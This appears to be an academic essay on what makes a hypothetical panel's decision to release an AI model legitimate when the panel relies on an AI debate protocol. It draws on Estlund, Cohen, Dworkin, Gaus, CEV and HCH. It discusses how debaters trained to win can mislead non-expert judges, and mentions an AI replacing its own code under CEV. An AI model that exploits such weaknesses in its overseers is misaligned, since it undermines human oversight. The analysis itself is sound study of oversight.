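# Legitimacy of AI-assisted oversight decisions under non-ideal deliberative conditions

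## What makes an oversight decision legitimate

An oversight decision is a decision to approve, restrict, release or withdraw an AI system or one of its outputs. Political philosophers have long asked what gives some people the right to decide for others, and the question applies here because oversight decisions affect many people who have no part in making them. It is harder to answer when the decision-makers cannot check the evidence themselves and rely on AI systems to sort it.

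In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a new AI model, and a panel of twelve people must decide whether it can be released to the public. Three of them are engineers. They have two days, and none of them can tell by inspecting the model how it will behave with millions of users. So they read a debate about whether the model is safe enough to release, in which two other AI systems, both supplied by the company, take opposite sides and attack each other's claims. On the second afternoon, the panel votes eight to four for release.

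Debate, in this technical sense, is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person, a panel or a weaker AI model; here it is the twelve. Debate is meant to help people judge work they cannot check themselves, such as a proof, a large body of code or an analysis of test results that is too long or too technical for any of them to go through. The hope is that a reader who would never have found an error alone may well recognise it once an opponent points to it, and that a system trained to win against such an opponent will learn to avoid claims it cannot defend.

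### Four questions about one vote

A member of the public who objects to the eight-to-four vote could mean several things by it.

She could mean that the panel got the answer wrong. Whether the model is safe enough depends partly on facts about the model and partly on how much risk some people may impose on others for a benefit, so the correct answer is partly a moral one. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) assumes only a minimal sense in which answers to such questions can be correct. If gender discrimination is unjust, for example, then it is true that it is unjust.

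Or she could accept that the answer was correct but complain that the panel had no good grounds for it. A panel that tossed a coin could be right without justification, and one that weighed good evidence carefully could be justified and still be wrong. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, Cristina Lafont argues that a decision in a deliberative democracy must also be manifestly correct to the people who must comply with it. If the eight who voted for release can say only that one debater sounded more convincing, they can give others very little reason to think the decision was correct.

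She could also accept the answer and the grounds but still ask who put these twelve in charge. Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone should have power because they have knowledge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, however skilled the doctor is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Simmons makes a related distinction about states. He holds that we can justify states by showing that having one is morally better than having none, but that a particular state gains the right to rule particular people only through their actual consent. By the same reasoning, proof that the world is better off with release panels would not show that this panel may decide for her.

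Finally, she might be reporting a fact about opinion: people do not accept the decision, and will not go along with it.

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a decision-maker or procedure to settle a matter for others, including those who disagree with the result. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* defines it similarly, in terms of a ruling organisation's standing to exercise its authority and power. A decision can be legitimate without being correct. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, and the panel needs the same room for error. If its rulings counted only when they were correct, everyone would have to settle the safety question for themselves before knowing whether to respect the ruling.

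What respect amounts to depends on the verdict. After a legitimate refusal the company must hold the model back, even if its own engineers are sure that the panel erred. After a legitimate approval the four dissenters may go on arguing in public, but they may not sabotage the launch. (Philosophers disagree over whether legitimate authority always brings a duty to obey, or whether such a duty needs further conditions. The panel's case does not turn on this.)

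Perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments measure, is the extent to which people regard a decision or procedure as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this sense, for the belief that lends rulers their prestige. In work on AI governance, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) separates this "sociological" legitimacy from "normative" legitimacy and notes that an authority can have the first without the second. For example, a panel that barely read its papers could win public trust with a well-designed press release. An authority can also have normative legitimacy that people fail to recognize. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that recognition depends on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable, so a decision that no one can explain looks arbitrary even when it is right.

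The political theorist David Beetham resists such a clean separation. He argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it, a standard that depends partly on people's opinions but does not simply measure them. This matters for the panel because a justification that no affected person could recognise as one would be an odd basis for a right to decide on their behalf. Still, a survey showing 70 per cent support for the panel would not answer the objector's question about standing.

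### Where legitimacy might come from

According to pure proceduralists, a decision is legitimate because an appropriately fair process produced it, whatever the decision is. They argue that people will never share a standard for judging outcomes, so only a fair way of resolving the dispute can make the result binding on those who lose. Each member of the panel has one vote. If each also had equal time to speak and both debaters had the same number of words, the decision to release is legitimate by this standard, and a refusal would have been equally legitimate had three votes gone the other way.

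Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair, since it gives everyone the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero. Yet almost nobody would accept a coin toss to decide whether to release a powerful AI model. Estlund infers that people want views to count in a decision because they expect those views to contain at least a little intelligence, which a coin toss lacks.

Among proceduralists, Thomas Christiano replies that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, and Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny reply that only democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others. These are good arguments for elections, but they help the panel much less, because its twelve members, however equal to one another, are deciding for millions of people who will live with the model but have no vote on the panel. Fabienne Peter's variant of proceduralism might help more. She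 asks for political fairness and also for epistemic fairness, which depends partly on how thoroughly participants have criticised the claims behind a proposal. On her view, the debate would count in the panel's favour simply as criticism, whether or not it made the verdict more accurate.

Instrumentalists hold that a decision procedure is legitimate if it produces good decisions, or better ones than the alternatives would. In Joseph Raz's influential version, one person normally has authority over another if the other person will probably do better at what they already have reason to do by following the first person's directives than by relying on their own judgment. Companies and users already have reason to avoid serious harm. On this view, the panel has authority over them if they would avoid more of that harm by following the panel than by trusting their own estimates.

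This reasoning does not require a panel, though. If one of the debaters, deciding alone, were right more often than the panel of twelve, then on a results-only account that debater should decide instead. Lafont argues more generally that a purely epistemic defence of democracy is really a commitment to rule by those who know, and supports democracy only so long as those who know turn out to be everybody. Some theorists would accept that consequence. Estlund rejects it because the people being ruled may not believe that the experts are experts. If knowledge conferred authority, whoever holds the true religion would be entitled to govern everyone else, including people who sincerely and mistakenly reject it. Against the utilitarian version, Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object instead that an appeal to total benefit convinces those who stand to gain but offers nothing to those who stand to lose.

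Estlund's own position, epistemic proceduralism, combines elements of both views. It holds that a procedure has authority if it tends to decide better than chance and if that case for it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. The procedure should also be the most accurate of those that are acceptable in this way. Legitimacy then comes from the procedure, as in pure proceduralism, but the procedure's authority depends partly on its accuracy.

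His model is the jury trial. An acquittal gives other people a duty not to punish the defendant privately, and a conviction gives the jailer a duty not to let the defendant go. Within limits, these duties hold even if the verdict is mistaken. They would not hold if juries decided at random, or if jurors made little effort to get the answer right.

The word "qualified" limits which objections can defeat a justification. Estlund disqualifies points of view that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others, but he doesn't give a complete list. A point of view can qualify without being true, so even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could still raise a qualified objection to coercion based on Catholic doctrine.

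People have rarely agreed to the procedures that govern them, but Estlund argues that a procedure can have authority over them as though they had consented, provided that refusing consent would have been morally wrong if they had been offered the chance. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse a decent jury system in a place that had no criminal justice. The parallel with the release panel is loose, because people without juries punish one another privately, whereas a society without a panel might wait or use an ordinary regulator.

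How accurate would the panel be? Condorcet's jury theorem, a result of 1785, suggests an optimistic answer. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. For twelve people, with a coin to break ties, the numbers are modest:

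| Chance that each member is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 51% | 53% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 25% |

Larger groups do better, but their accuracy rises more slowly with size than enthusiasts suppose. Estlund says that if a thousand people are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. The probability is in fact about 73 per cent, and it takes ten thousand people to reach 98 per cent. Estlund does not rely on the theorem, however. Real choices often have more than two options, nobody can say how far above chance the members are, and people with a shared bias can easily do worse than chance, as the last row of the table illustrates. The panel also has a problem with independence, because all twelve members read the same transcript and one misleading argument can mislead them all.

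Acceptability may be harder to achieve than accuracy. A resident might distrust the debate because the company that wants the release also supplied both debaters. Her doubt is neither crazy nor vicious, so it presumably qualifies, and statistics she cannot check may not remove it. Whether a panel can meet the acceptability requirement depends heavily on the part of his list that Estlund leaves open. If distrust of AI advisers in general is a qualified point of view, no panel that relies on a debate can meet the requirement.

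Even so, epistemic proceduralism suits the case better than its rivals. It explains why a coin toss would not bind the four who voted against release, and how the panel's decision could still bind them even if it was mistaken, which is hard to explain on a results-only account. But it also makes the panel's authority depend on evidence about how well people judge. If people who read AI debates turn out to judge no better than chance, the panel loses that authority.

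### Two ideals of deliberation

To explain why discussion should lead towards good answers, political philosophers often start from an ideal procedure in which participants are equal, informed, sincere, unhurried and moved only by reasons. Two versions of this ideal have shaped much of the later argument.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas introduced the ideal speech situation, in which people assess one another's claims on reason and evidence alone, free of physical and psychological pressure, and want only to reach a rational consensus. Its rules are short:

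- Everyone who is competent to speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion.
- Everyone may introduce any assertion.
- Everyone may express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- No one may use coercion, from inside the discussion or outside it, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

The phrase belongs to Habermas's general account of truth. Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, points out that Habermas's account of practical deliberation, which concerns what people ought to do, differs slightly. In that account, all affected people or their proxies have an equal say, untainted by prejudice, dishonesty or differences in wealth and power. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, adds that each participant must take up the perspective of all the others and ask whether everyone could will the proposed norm from their own position. He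 thinks that Kant's moral test calls for an actual exchange, although it looks like something a person could run alone.

In Joshua Cohen's ideal of deliberation, set out in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), participants set an agenda, propose solutions, give reasons for them, and settle on one. Cohen holds that outcomes are democratically legitimate if and only if they could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals, and he gives four conditions for a procedure that captures this ideal.

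1. Deliberation is free. Participants regard themselves as bound only by its results and its preconditions, with no prior authority limiting what they may consider, and they take the fact that they reached a decision this way as sufficient reason to act on it.
2. It is reasoned. Anyone who makes, supports or criticises a proposal must give reasons, in the expectation that these, and not the speaker's power, will decide its fate.
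3. The parties are equal, both formally and substantively. The rules make no distinctions between persons, so anyone can put an item on the agenda and all have an equal voice in the decision; and the existing distribution of power and resources does not shape anyone's chances to contribute.
4. It aims at a consensus that rests on reasons persuasive to everyone committed to acting on the result. If none emerges, the participants vote under some form of majority rule.

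Because Cohen's ideal allows voting, the panel can still meet it despite an eight-to-four split. The panel would fall short if the vote merely counted the opinions members had brought with them, without any serious attempt to persuade. Cohen offers the procedure as a model for institutions to mirror as far as possible, though this recommendation has critics.

Equality is the hardest of his conditions to define. In *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, Peter distinguishes a weak criterion, which gives everyone the same general means of taking part, from a strong one, which depends on whether people can use those means effectively. For the panel, the weak criterion might mean twelve copies of the transcript and equal speaking time, which would make the nine members without technical training formally equal to the three engineers. The strong criterion might require teaching the nine enough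 about AI evaluation to challenge the engineers. But somebody has to decide what that teaching contains, including which risks count as serious, so the panel would be given judgments it was supposed to debate. Peter concludes that either criterion threatens legitimacy, because the weak one leaves participants effectively unequal and the strong one removes contested questions from debate.

### What the panel lacks

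Cohen and Habermas were describing an idealised model rather than a real meeting. Cohen later wrote that they had stipulated away inequalities of power in order to present it; a reader quotes the passage in a comment on *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. Non-ideal conditions are the actual limits of time, knowledge, attention, equality, honesty and independence under which people decide. The panel faces all of these limits, along with two restrictions on who takes part and what they may discuss.

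| In the ideal procedure | In the panel's two days |
|---|---|
| No deadline | A launch date is waiting |
| Full information | Members cannot test the model and see only the evidence that the debaters raise |
| Steady attention | The transcript is long and technical, and some members skim it |
| Equal power to contribute | Nine members tend to follow the three engineers, and the debaters argue better than anyone in the room |
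| Sincere speakers | Each debater's task is to win, whichever side it has |
| Independence | The company supplied the debaters and will profit from a yes |
| Everyone affected takes part | Twelve people decide, and nobody has asked the millions of others |
| An open agenda | Somebody else wrote a yes-or-no question, so a limited or staged release never comes up |

Only some of these gaps can be repaired. Estlund warns against concluding that something is impossible because it will never happen, since people are capable of many things that everyone knows they will not do, and the unlikelihood does not excuse them. The member who skims could read closely, an outside body could supply the debaters, and whoever wrote the question could add a third option. Critics may fairly blame the panel and its conveners for such failings. But no amount of effort would give every affected person unlimited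 time to speak, or give nine lay members within two days the knowledge that the ideal presupposes.

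## How ideal reasoners are supposed to justify a real decision

No release panel can match the ideal procedure, but defenders of its vote may still appeal to that procedure, because an ideal can support a real decision in at least four ways. Writers on deliberation often shift from one to another, although each depends on different facts about the panel.

### Four arguments from the ideal to the panel

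The argument from agreement looks only at the outcome.

1. Ideal reasoners who considered this model would agree to release it.
2. If ideal reasoners would agree to an outcome, it is legitimate to impose that outcome on everyone affected.
3. Therefore, it is legitimate to release the model.

The argument works only if informed and unbiased people would release the model, and if whoever uses the argument has some way of knowing that. The panel itself hardly matters, because if ideal reasoners would approve the release, the argument supports a coin toss in favour of it as much as it supports the eight votes. If they would not approve it, the argument gives the votes no support, even when the panel made an honest mistake.

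The argument from resemblance looks at how the panel works.

1. In the ideal procedure, equality, information, sincerity and the exchange of reasons make the result legitimate.
2. The panel has these features to a considerable degree.
3. The more of these features a procedure has, the more legitimate its results are.
4. Therefore, the panel's decision has considerable legitimacy.

This justification requires panel members who read the transcript, listened to one another and were open to changing their minds. It also requires legitimacy to increase gradually, so that a panel with half the features of ideal deliberation gets a fair part of the benefit. That is doubtful if features that help in combination can do harm on their own.

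The argument from tracking looks at the panel's results over many cases.

1. The outcomes that the ideal procedure would reach are the right ones.
2. The panel tends to reach those outcomes.
3. A procedure that tends to reach the right outcomes has authority, even when it errs.
4. Therefore, the panel's decision is legitimate.

If a decision is justified by matching what ideal reasoners would decide, the panel that makes it need not resemble them. Even a clerk with a checklist would do, provided the clerk's decisions matched. But someone has to show that they match, for example by giving panels test cases with known answers. This is possible for factual questions, such as whether a model will help a user write malware, but not for how much risk the public should bear, because there are no known answers to test against.

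The argument from acceptance looks at what people could say about the procedure once they know its faults.

1. A procedure has authority over people if all reasonable people could accept it while knowing how it really works.
2. All reasonable people could accept this panel, knowing that it had two days, that some members skimmed and that the company supplied the debaters.
3. Therefore, the panel's decision is legitimate.

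Here the panel must be open about its defects and compare well with the alternatives. A reasonable person who learned that an outside body could have supplied the debaters at little cost might well refuse to accept the panel. Epistemic proceduralism combines this argument with a modest version of the tracking argument, since it requires a procedure to be acceptable and to produce better results than chance.

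### Agreements that nobody made

The argument from agreement is appealing because it resembles an appeal to a real contract. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Dworkin asks why an agreement that nobody made should count for anything. He is criticizing Rawls's "original position", an imagined meeting at which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. If people have signed a contract, their signature is a reason to hold them to it, even if one of them misjudged his interests. A hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it gives no such reason.

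In Dworkin's example, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Perhaps he would have agreed to the proposal before the game, but he is not bound by a promise he never made. Saying that he would have agreed is a way of saying that the proposal is obviously fair. If he could rebut that claim, the fact that he would have agreed would give him no further reason to throw the hand in.

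Sometimes hypothetical agreement doesn't even suggest a good reason. Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100 because I did not know its value, and on Tuesday I find out. No court should make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. Likewise, if a town would have accepted a new model in January, before anyone had reported its failures, that doesn't mean it accepts the model in March.

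Dworkin does allow that hypothetical consent can matter. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would consent. The man was already inclined to consent, so he loses nothing by not being asked. A few oversight decisions are like this, such as an emergency fix to a model that is already harming its users. The release panel's case is different because someone could ask the public.

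Contractualists, who explain justice or right conduct by what people would agree to under suitable conditions, can accept most of this. Rawls's own answer, which Dworkin quotes, is that the conditions of the original position are ones that "we do in fact accept", or that philosophical argument could persuade us to accept. We make the parties ignorant of their talents because we already think that talented people should not get to write the rules in their own favour. On this reading, we use the imagined agreement to work out what our convictions imply, without claiming that it binds us as a real agreement would. T. M. Scanlon's version relies even less on a bargain. He holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every set of principles that permitted it as a basis for informed, unforced agreement.

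Dworkin himself used hypothetical reasoning in his theory of justice, as did Rawls (Clayton, 2015, *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*).

The contractualist reply is good, but it weakens the argument from agreement. If ideal reasoners would agree to release the model, then presumably there are good reasons to release it, and the panel should be able to state them. Adding that ideal reasoners would find those reasons convincing doesn't make them stronger. Good reasons also wouldn't settle who gave these twelve people the authority to decide.

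### Why a vote does not work like a contract

A defender of the panel could give up on agreement as a direct source of legitimacy and combine two of the other arguments: a procedure that resembles the ideal one may tend to reach the same outcomes because of the resemblance. Estlund (2003), in *The Democracy/Contractualism Analogy*, finds versions of this idea in Rawls, William Nelson, Joshua Cohen and Brian Barry. He allows that Cohen may instead value the resemblance for its own sake, but thinks his own objection would be damaging either way. The idea is attractive because people who disagree about what is just will also disagree about which procedures produce just results. If resemblance were enough, they could settle the second dispute without settling the first.

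Estlund tests the idea on a case that he thinks no reasonable person could dispute, a famine that a country could easily avoid with little sacrifice from anyone. Famines rarely affect more than a few per cent of a population, so a well-fed majority can outvote the victims. A selfish majority could be expected to do this, but Estlund claims that the vote goes wrong even if voters are as considerate as the parties to Scanlon's imagined contract.

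In that contract, a single reasonable objection defeats a proposal. Each party can therefore look after her own interests, within reason, and leave the others to look after theirs. Estlund illustrates this with four people, w, x, y and z, and four options, using higher numbers for weightier objections.

| Person | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
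| x | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The parties take account of one another by following a rule that a party may veto an option only if at least one remaining alternative faces no objection as strong as hers. So x may veto B, because nobody's objection to A is higher than 2. But if the four take a majority vote instead, and each still votes in her own interest, B wins by three to one because it suits w, y and z perfectly. If B is the full release of an AI model, x might represent the people whose voices the model will let fraudsters copy. She could also represent a much larger group, up to 49 per cent of the voters.

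Estlund thinks one possible repair, giving everyone a real veto, would be absurd in a country of millions. Even if all voters were conscientious, some would be misinformed and block proposals to which nobody had a reasonable objection. The rule would also favour the status quo for no good reason.

The other repair is for voters to take up other people's objections and vote against anything that somebody could reasonably reject. This would protect x. But these voters are asking what justice requires, which Estlund calls the primary question, and the parties to the contract cannot ask it because the theory defines justice by what they would agree to. If their agreement depended on their own views of justice, we would have to know what justice is before we could use the theory to find out. So voters who protect minorities behave quite unlike the imagined parties. If they produce just results,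 it is because they care about justice, not because they resemble the parties. Estlund leaves open whether real democracies tend to produce just results.

His case against the veto is about large societies. A panel of twelve could require unanimity, as many juries do, and in this case the four dissenters would have stopped the release. Unanimity's bias towards the status quo might even be welcome where a release is hard to reverse. But it would give a veto only to the twelve people who happen to be on the panel, not to those whose voices the fraudsters will copy. To protect them, the members have to ask whether anybody outside the panel has a reasonable objection, and somebody has to raise it in the debate.

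### How far to idealise

Anyone who appeals to ideal reasoners has to say how much those reasoners differ from actual people. Suppose a resident opposes the release because she has heard a false rumour that the model has already killed someone. If her objection counts as it stands, one rumour can block any decision. Philosophers therefore usually correct people's beliefs and reasoning before asking what they would accept, a step they call idealisation.

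If the correction is small, people will still disagree. The resident stops believing the rumour but still thinks no convenience is worth a slight chance of disaster, while her neighbour thinks this one is. A drastic correction, which gives everyone full information and removes all their errors and prejudices, makes agreement more likely, though still far from guaranteed. But the resident can then fairly ask why a corrected version of herself that is so unlike her should speak for her.

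Too much idealisation can also remove the problem that the agreement was meant to solve. Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, makes this point against David Gauthier, who explains a constitution's authority by how people did or would choose it. Gauthier's choosers start out useful to one another and grow into "civic friends" with equal respect for everyone's aims. Estlund objects that if they have become impartial, it is unclear why they would still need a constitution to stop them harming each other. Gauthier seems to answer that they are impartial when they choose the constitution and mostly self-interested afterwards.

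Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend public justification, the requirement that each person subject to a coercive rule should have sufficient reason of her own to accept it. These reasons can differ. A nurse might support release panels because she fears bad medical advice, and a priest because of his faith. Both philosophers favour moderate idealisation. For Gaus, people have the reasons they would recognise after a respectable amount of good reasoning from what they already believe and value. He links this to blame, since we can fairly blame someone for ignoring a reason she could have seen with reasonable effort, but not for missing one that only a perfect mind would notice.

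David Enoch, a critic of public justification, doubts that there is a principled reason to stop at this point. The requirement was attractive because it seemed wrong to subject people to rules they reject. The actual resident still rejects the panel, and it is little comfort to her that an improved version of herself would accept it. If it is acceptable to overrule her for the sake of somewhat better reasoning, it is unclear why it would not be acceptable to do so for the sake of the best reasoning.

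Enoch also asks why we should idealise at all. The obvious reason is that informed and careful people are more likely to be right, much as we consult a working watch because it is more likely to show the correct time. But this assumes that the right answer is independent of what ideal people would say, so someone who believes that ideal people's agreement makes an answer right cannot give that reason.

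Gaus can reply that the reasons he attributes to the resident are really hers, and that we already treat people this way when we hold a driver responsible for a speed limit she did not bother to read. David Sobel answers Enoch's general question by pointing out that people want things as they really are. Someone who orders a dish without knowing it is spoiled does not want that dish, and correcting his belief serves a desire he already has.

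These replies justify correcting the rumour, but they do much less to justify changing the resident's attitude to risk, because that attitude is not a mistake about what she wants. Since the panel's disagreement is partly about risk, an idealisation that changes the resident little enough to still represent her will probably not settle whether to release the model.

Ideal reasoners might still justify a rule for making the decision. Gaus asks which rules everyone would rank above having no rule at all, and lets a society settle on one of these even if people disagree about which is best. For example, people who disagree about whether a release should take seven votes or ten might all prefer either rule to none. This is close to the argument from acceptance, and it seems to me the most promising use of idealised people in the panel's case. But much depends on what "no rule" means. If it means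 that the company releases whatever it likes, the company's engineers may prefer that to any strict panel, which would make strict panels ineligible. Gaus accepted a similar result for states, arguing that public justification tends to favour less coercion.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed that machines work out what idealised people would want. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He supposes that engineers know how to give an extremely powerful AI a stable goal, and asks what that goal should be.

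His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for B, because that is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to all of humanity and to much harder questions. In outline, the AI would do the following:

1. Model people's minds in as much detail as the task needs.
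2. Estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further in one another's company.
3. Look for wishes on which these extrapolated people agree. This is not a simple majority vote, since a strong and settled preference of 10 per cent might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 per cent.
4. Act on the wishes that cohere, which could include replacing the AI's own code with something humanity would prefer.

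If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely". *What I Think, If Not Why* describes this extrapolation as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species, or the settled views people might reach after working through their inconsistencies.

Yudkowsky's measure of "distance" corresponds closely to the idealisation dilemma. The distance of an extrapolated wish is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree once it was explained, at medium distance she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky suggested at first that distance should weaken positive instructions much faster than warnings, so that our remote future selves could easily stop something but could rarely order it. By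 the end of the essay he had made this rule optional, and he said that parts of the text were out of date within two days.

When coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is used to choose outcomes, it relies on the argument from agreement, because it takes the right thing to do to be whatever suitably improved people would jointly want. It also needs the argument from tracking, because the outcome is chosen using a machine's estimate of those wishes, which may be wrong.

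Yudkowsky does not claim that this would give the AI a right to rule. He writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. He is stricter about humans who claim to act on someone else's volition. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. By that standard, a release panel may not cite what the public would want on reflection as a reason to dismiss what the public tells it.

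He justifies running such a system partly on grounds of fairness, because the programmers are ordinary people and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He looks for a rule that does not favour his own side by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of making a mistake. He would advise them to extrapolate from the whole world rather than write their present values into it. They would give him the same advice, so he follows it. This is an argument from acceptance in which bitter opponents take the place of the reasonable people.

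Yudkowsky's proposal does not remove the problem of the outvoted minority. He concedes that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, who would then be in the position of x in Estlund's table. He rejects adding a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would be imposing their own list on everyone. He considers a different safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome before the system starts and can only say yes or no. If the theory requires such a judge, one actual person would again be deciding for everyone, after seeing a prediction that nobody else has seen.

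### HCH and idealised reflection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has tried to define good judgment without changing anyone's character. In an early version from 2012, he imagined a person in a simulated environment who has as much time and computing power as she likes, then writes down a goal for an AI to pursue. Nobody could run the simulation, so the AI would have to reason about what she would write.

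HCH, which he proposed in 2016, is more definite. It stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that is recursive like the process it describes. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. If Hugh has to prove a theorem too hard for him, he might see that it would follow from three simpler claims and give each claim to a different copy. The copies split their claims in the same way until they reach claims they can prove unaided, and each copy returns its answer to the one who asked.

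If each copy works for one day and may ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion copies and does roughly three million years of work. It is unclear whether this amounts to three million years of thinking, since one day is not enough to learn calculus. That depends on whether people can break hard problems into parts that somebody can solve in a day without seeing the whole.

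The definition also has gaps. If every copy passes its question on, no copy ever answers it. More than one pattern of answers can fit the definition, including one in which an answer brainwashes each reader into repeating it.

Christiano considered HCH the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. Practical systems would only approximate it, for instance with a model trained to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model. He was unsure whether such systems could be both as capable as the underlying technology and faithful to the person's judgment. This is mainly an argument from tracking, in which HCH's infinite tree is the standard the real system should match.

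HCH partly escapes the idealisation dilemma. Each copy of Hugh has his ordinary knowledge and values, so it is easier to treat the tree's answer as his own than a flawless stranger's. But the copies also share his blind spots. If Hugh trusts fluent writers too readily, so does everyone he consults. Each tree is also built from only one person, so twelve trees, one for each member of the release panel, could still split eight to four, and HCH offers no way to choose among them.

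Christiano treats who may decide as a separate question. In later writing he hopes that AI will give people the time and safety to work out slowly what they want, and that they will delegate only when they trust an AI's judgment more than their own. He can imagine an AI that reasons about what humans would want instead of asking them, but not until everyone is ready for it. He also expects any such arrangement to benefit some people at the expense of others. So permission has to come from actual people rather than from the ideal.

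A more recent proposal, *Legitimate Deliberation*, tries to make legitimacy itself the target for AI systems. It uses the word mainly to mean the quality of reasoning, but deliberately keeps the association with legitimate government. Such an AI would accept its own future conclusions only if it expected to reach them legitimately, so approval obtained by manipulating people would not count. The post warns against simply maximising people's endorsement, because the highest-scoring option would probably exploit some flaw in their judgment.

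It lists dozens of marks of good reasoning, from logical validity to whether relevant people can object, and expects no simple theory to capture them all. One commenter replies that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict just as their values do, and that different starting points could lead each side to an end state the other would reject. He advises applying the ideas we have to the conflicts among them, case by case. In the panel's case, the resident and the company would first have to agree on a fair way to decide whether the company may supply the debaters.

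## When moving closer to the ideal makes decisions worse

The argument from resemblance supports Cohen's advice that institutions should mirror the ideal procedure "so far as possible". Under this doctrine, called mirroring, the release panel's conveners should give both debaters the same number of words and all twelve members the same time to speak, supply more information, and correct prejudices where they find them.

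Suppose, though, that the panel has two defects. The debater arguing for release is much more persuasive than its opponent, and most members distrust technology companies so strongly that they discount anything in a company's favour. These defects happen to cancel out. The conveners then hold a workshop that reduces the members' prejudice against companies. The members are now fairer-minded, as the ideal requires, but nothing offsets the advantage of the more persuasive debater, so they start approving models that they would rightly have refused before the workshop.

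### The theorem of second best

The problem of second best is that when one condition of an ideal fails, meeting the other conditions may no longer be best. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, adapt an example from Estlund's later work. A doctor prescribes pill A for a critical heart condition and pill B for A's debilitating side effects. Ideally the patient takes both. If the pharmacy has run out of A, taking B alone is closer to the ideal than taking nothing, but B has no side effects to treat.

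Moving closer to an ideal by degrees can also make the outcome worse. In *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*, Daoust imagines a man with a blood clot. Ten millilitres of an anticoagulant would cure him, 12 would kill him, and without treatment he would survive but in great pain. The 12-millilitre dose is much closer to the ideal than no dose, but its outcome is much worse.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general theorem about such cases in 1956, in a paper on tariffs and taxes. Hammerton and Patra put it roughly as follows. Some value y depends on two quantities, x and z, and is highest when x = x\* and z = z\*. If z\* is out of reach, x\* may no longer be the best choice of x, because the right amount of x may depend on how much z there is. The best z still available also need not be the one nearest to z\*.

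Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that Lipsey and Lancaster's own version of the theory concerns the rates at which quantities should trade off against each other. If an obstacle keeps one of these rates from being right, keeping the others at their ideal levels may be a mistake.

Daoust applies the theorem to argument. He gives a pair of arguers three scores between 0 and 1: r for how well they offer and respond to reasons, i for how much they interact and listen, and w for how little they care about winning. In his model, accuracy is rw + wi + ir, so it rises with each score if the others are held fixed. But the arguers have limited time and energy, so he constrains the scores by r + w²i² + (w² + i²)/4 = 1.

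| Case | r | w | i | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect arguers without limits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Best result within the limits | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Best result within the limits if nobody may care about winning | 0.522 | 1 | 0.427 | 1.172 |

In Daoust's equations, making the arguers perfectly disinterested uses up effort they need for listening and reasoning, so accuracy falls. He made up the equations, so they show only that this can happen. But he also cites a more realistic case from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in which two engineers disagree about the design of a bridge. Each collects the advantages of one design and the drawbacks of the other, and then they judge each other's arguments. If people find it easier to evaluate arguments than to think of them, this takes less work than having both engineers study both designs. So even though the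 panel's debaters fall short of the ideal by trying to win, perhaps the conveners should not change that.

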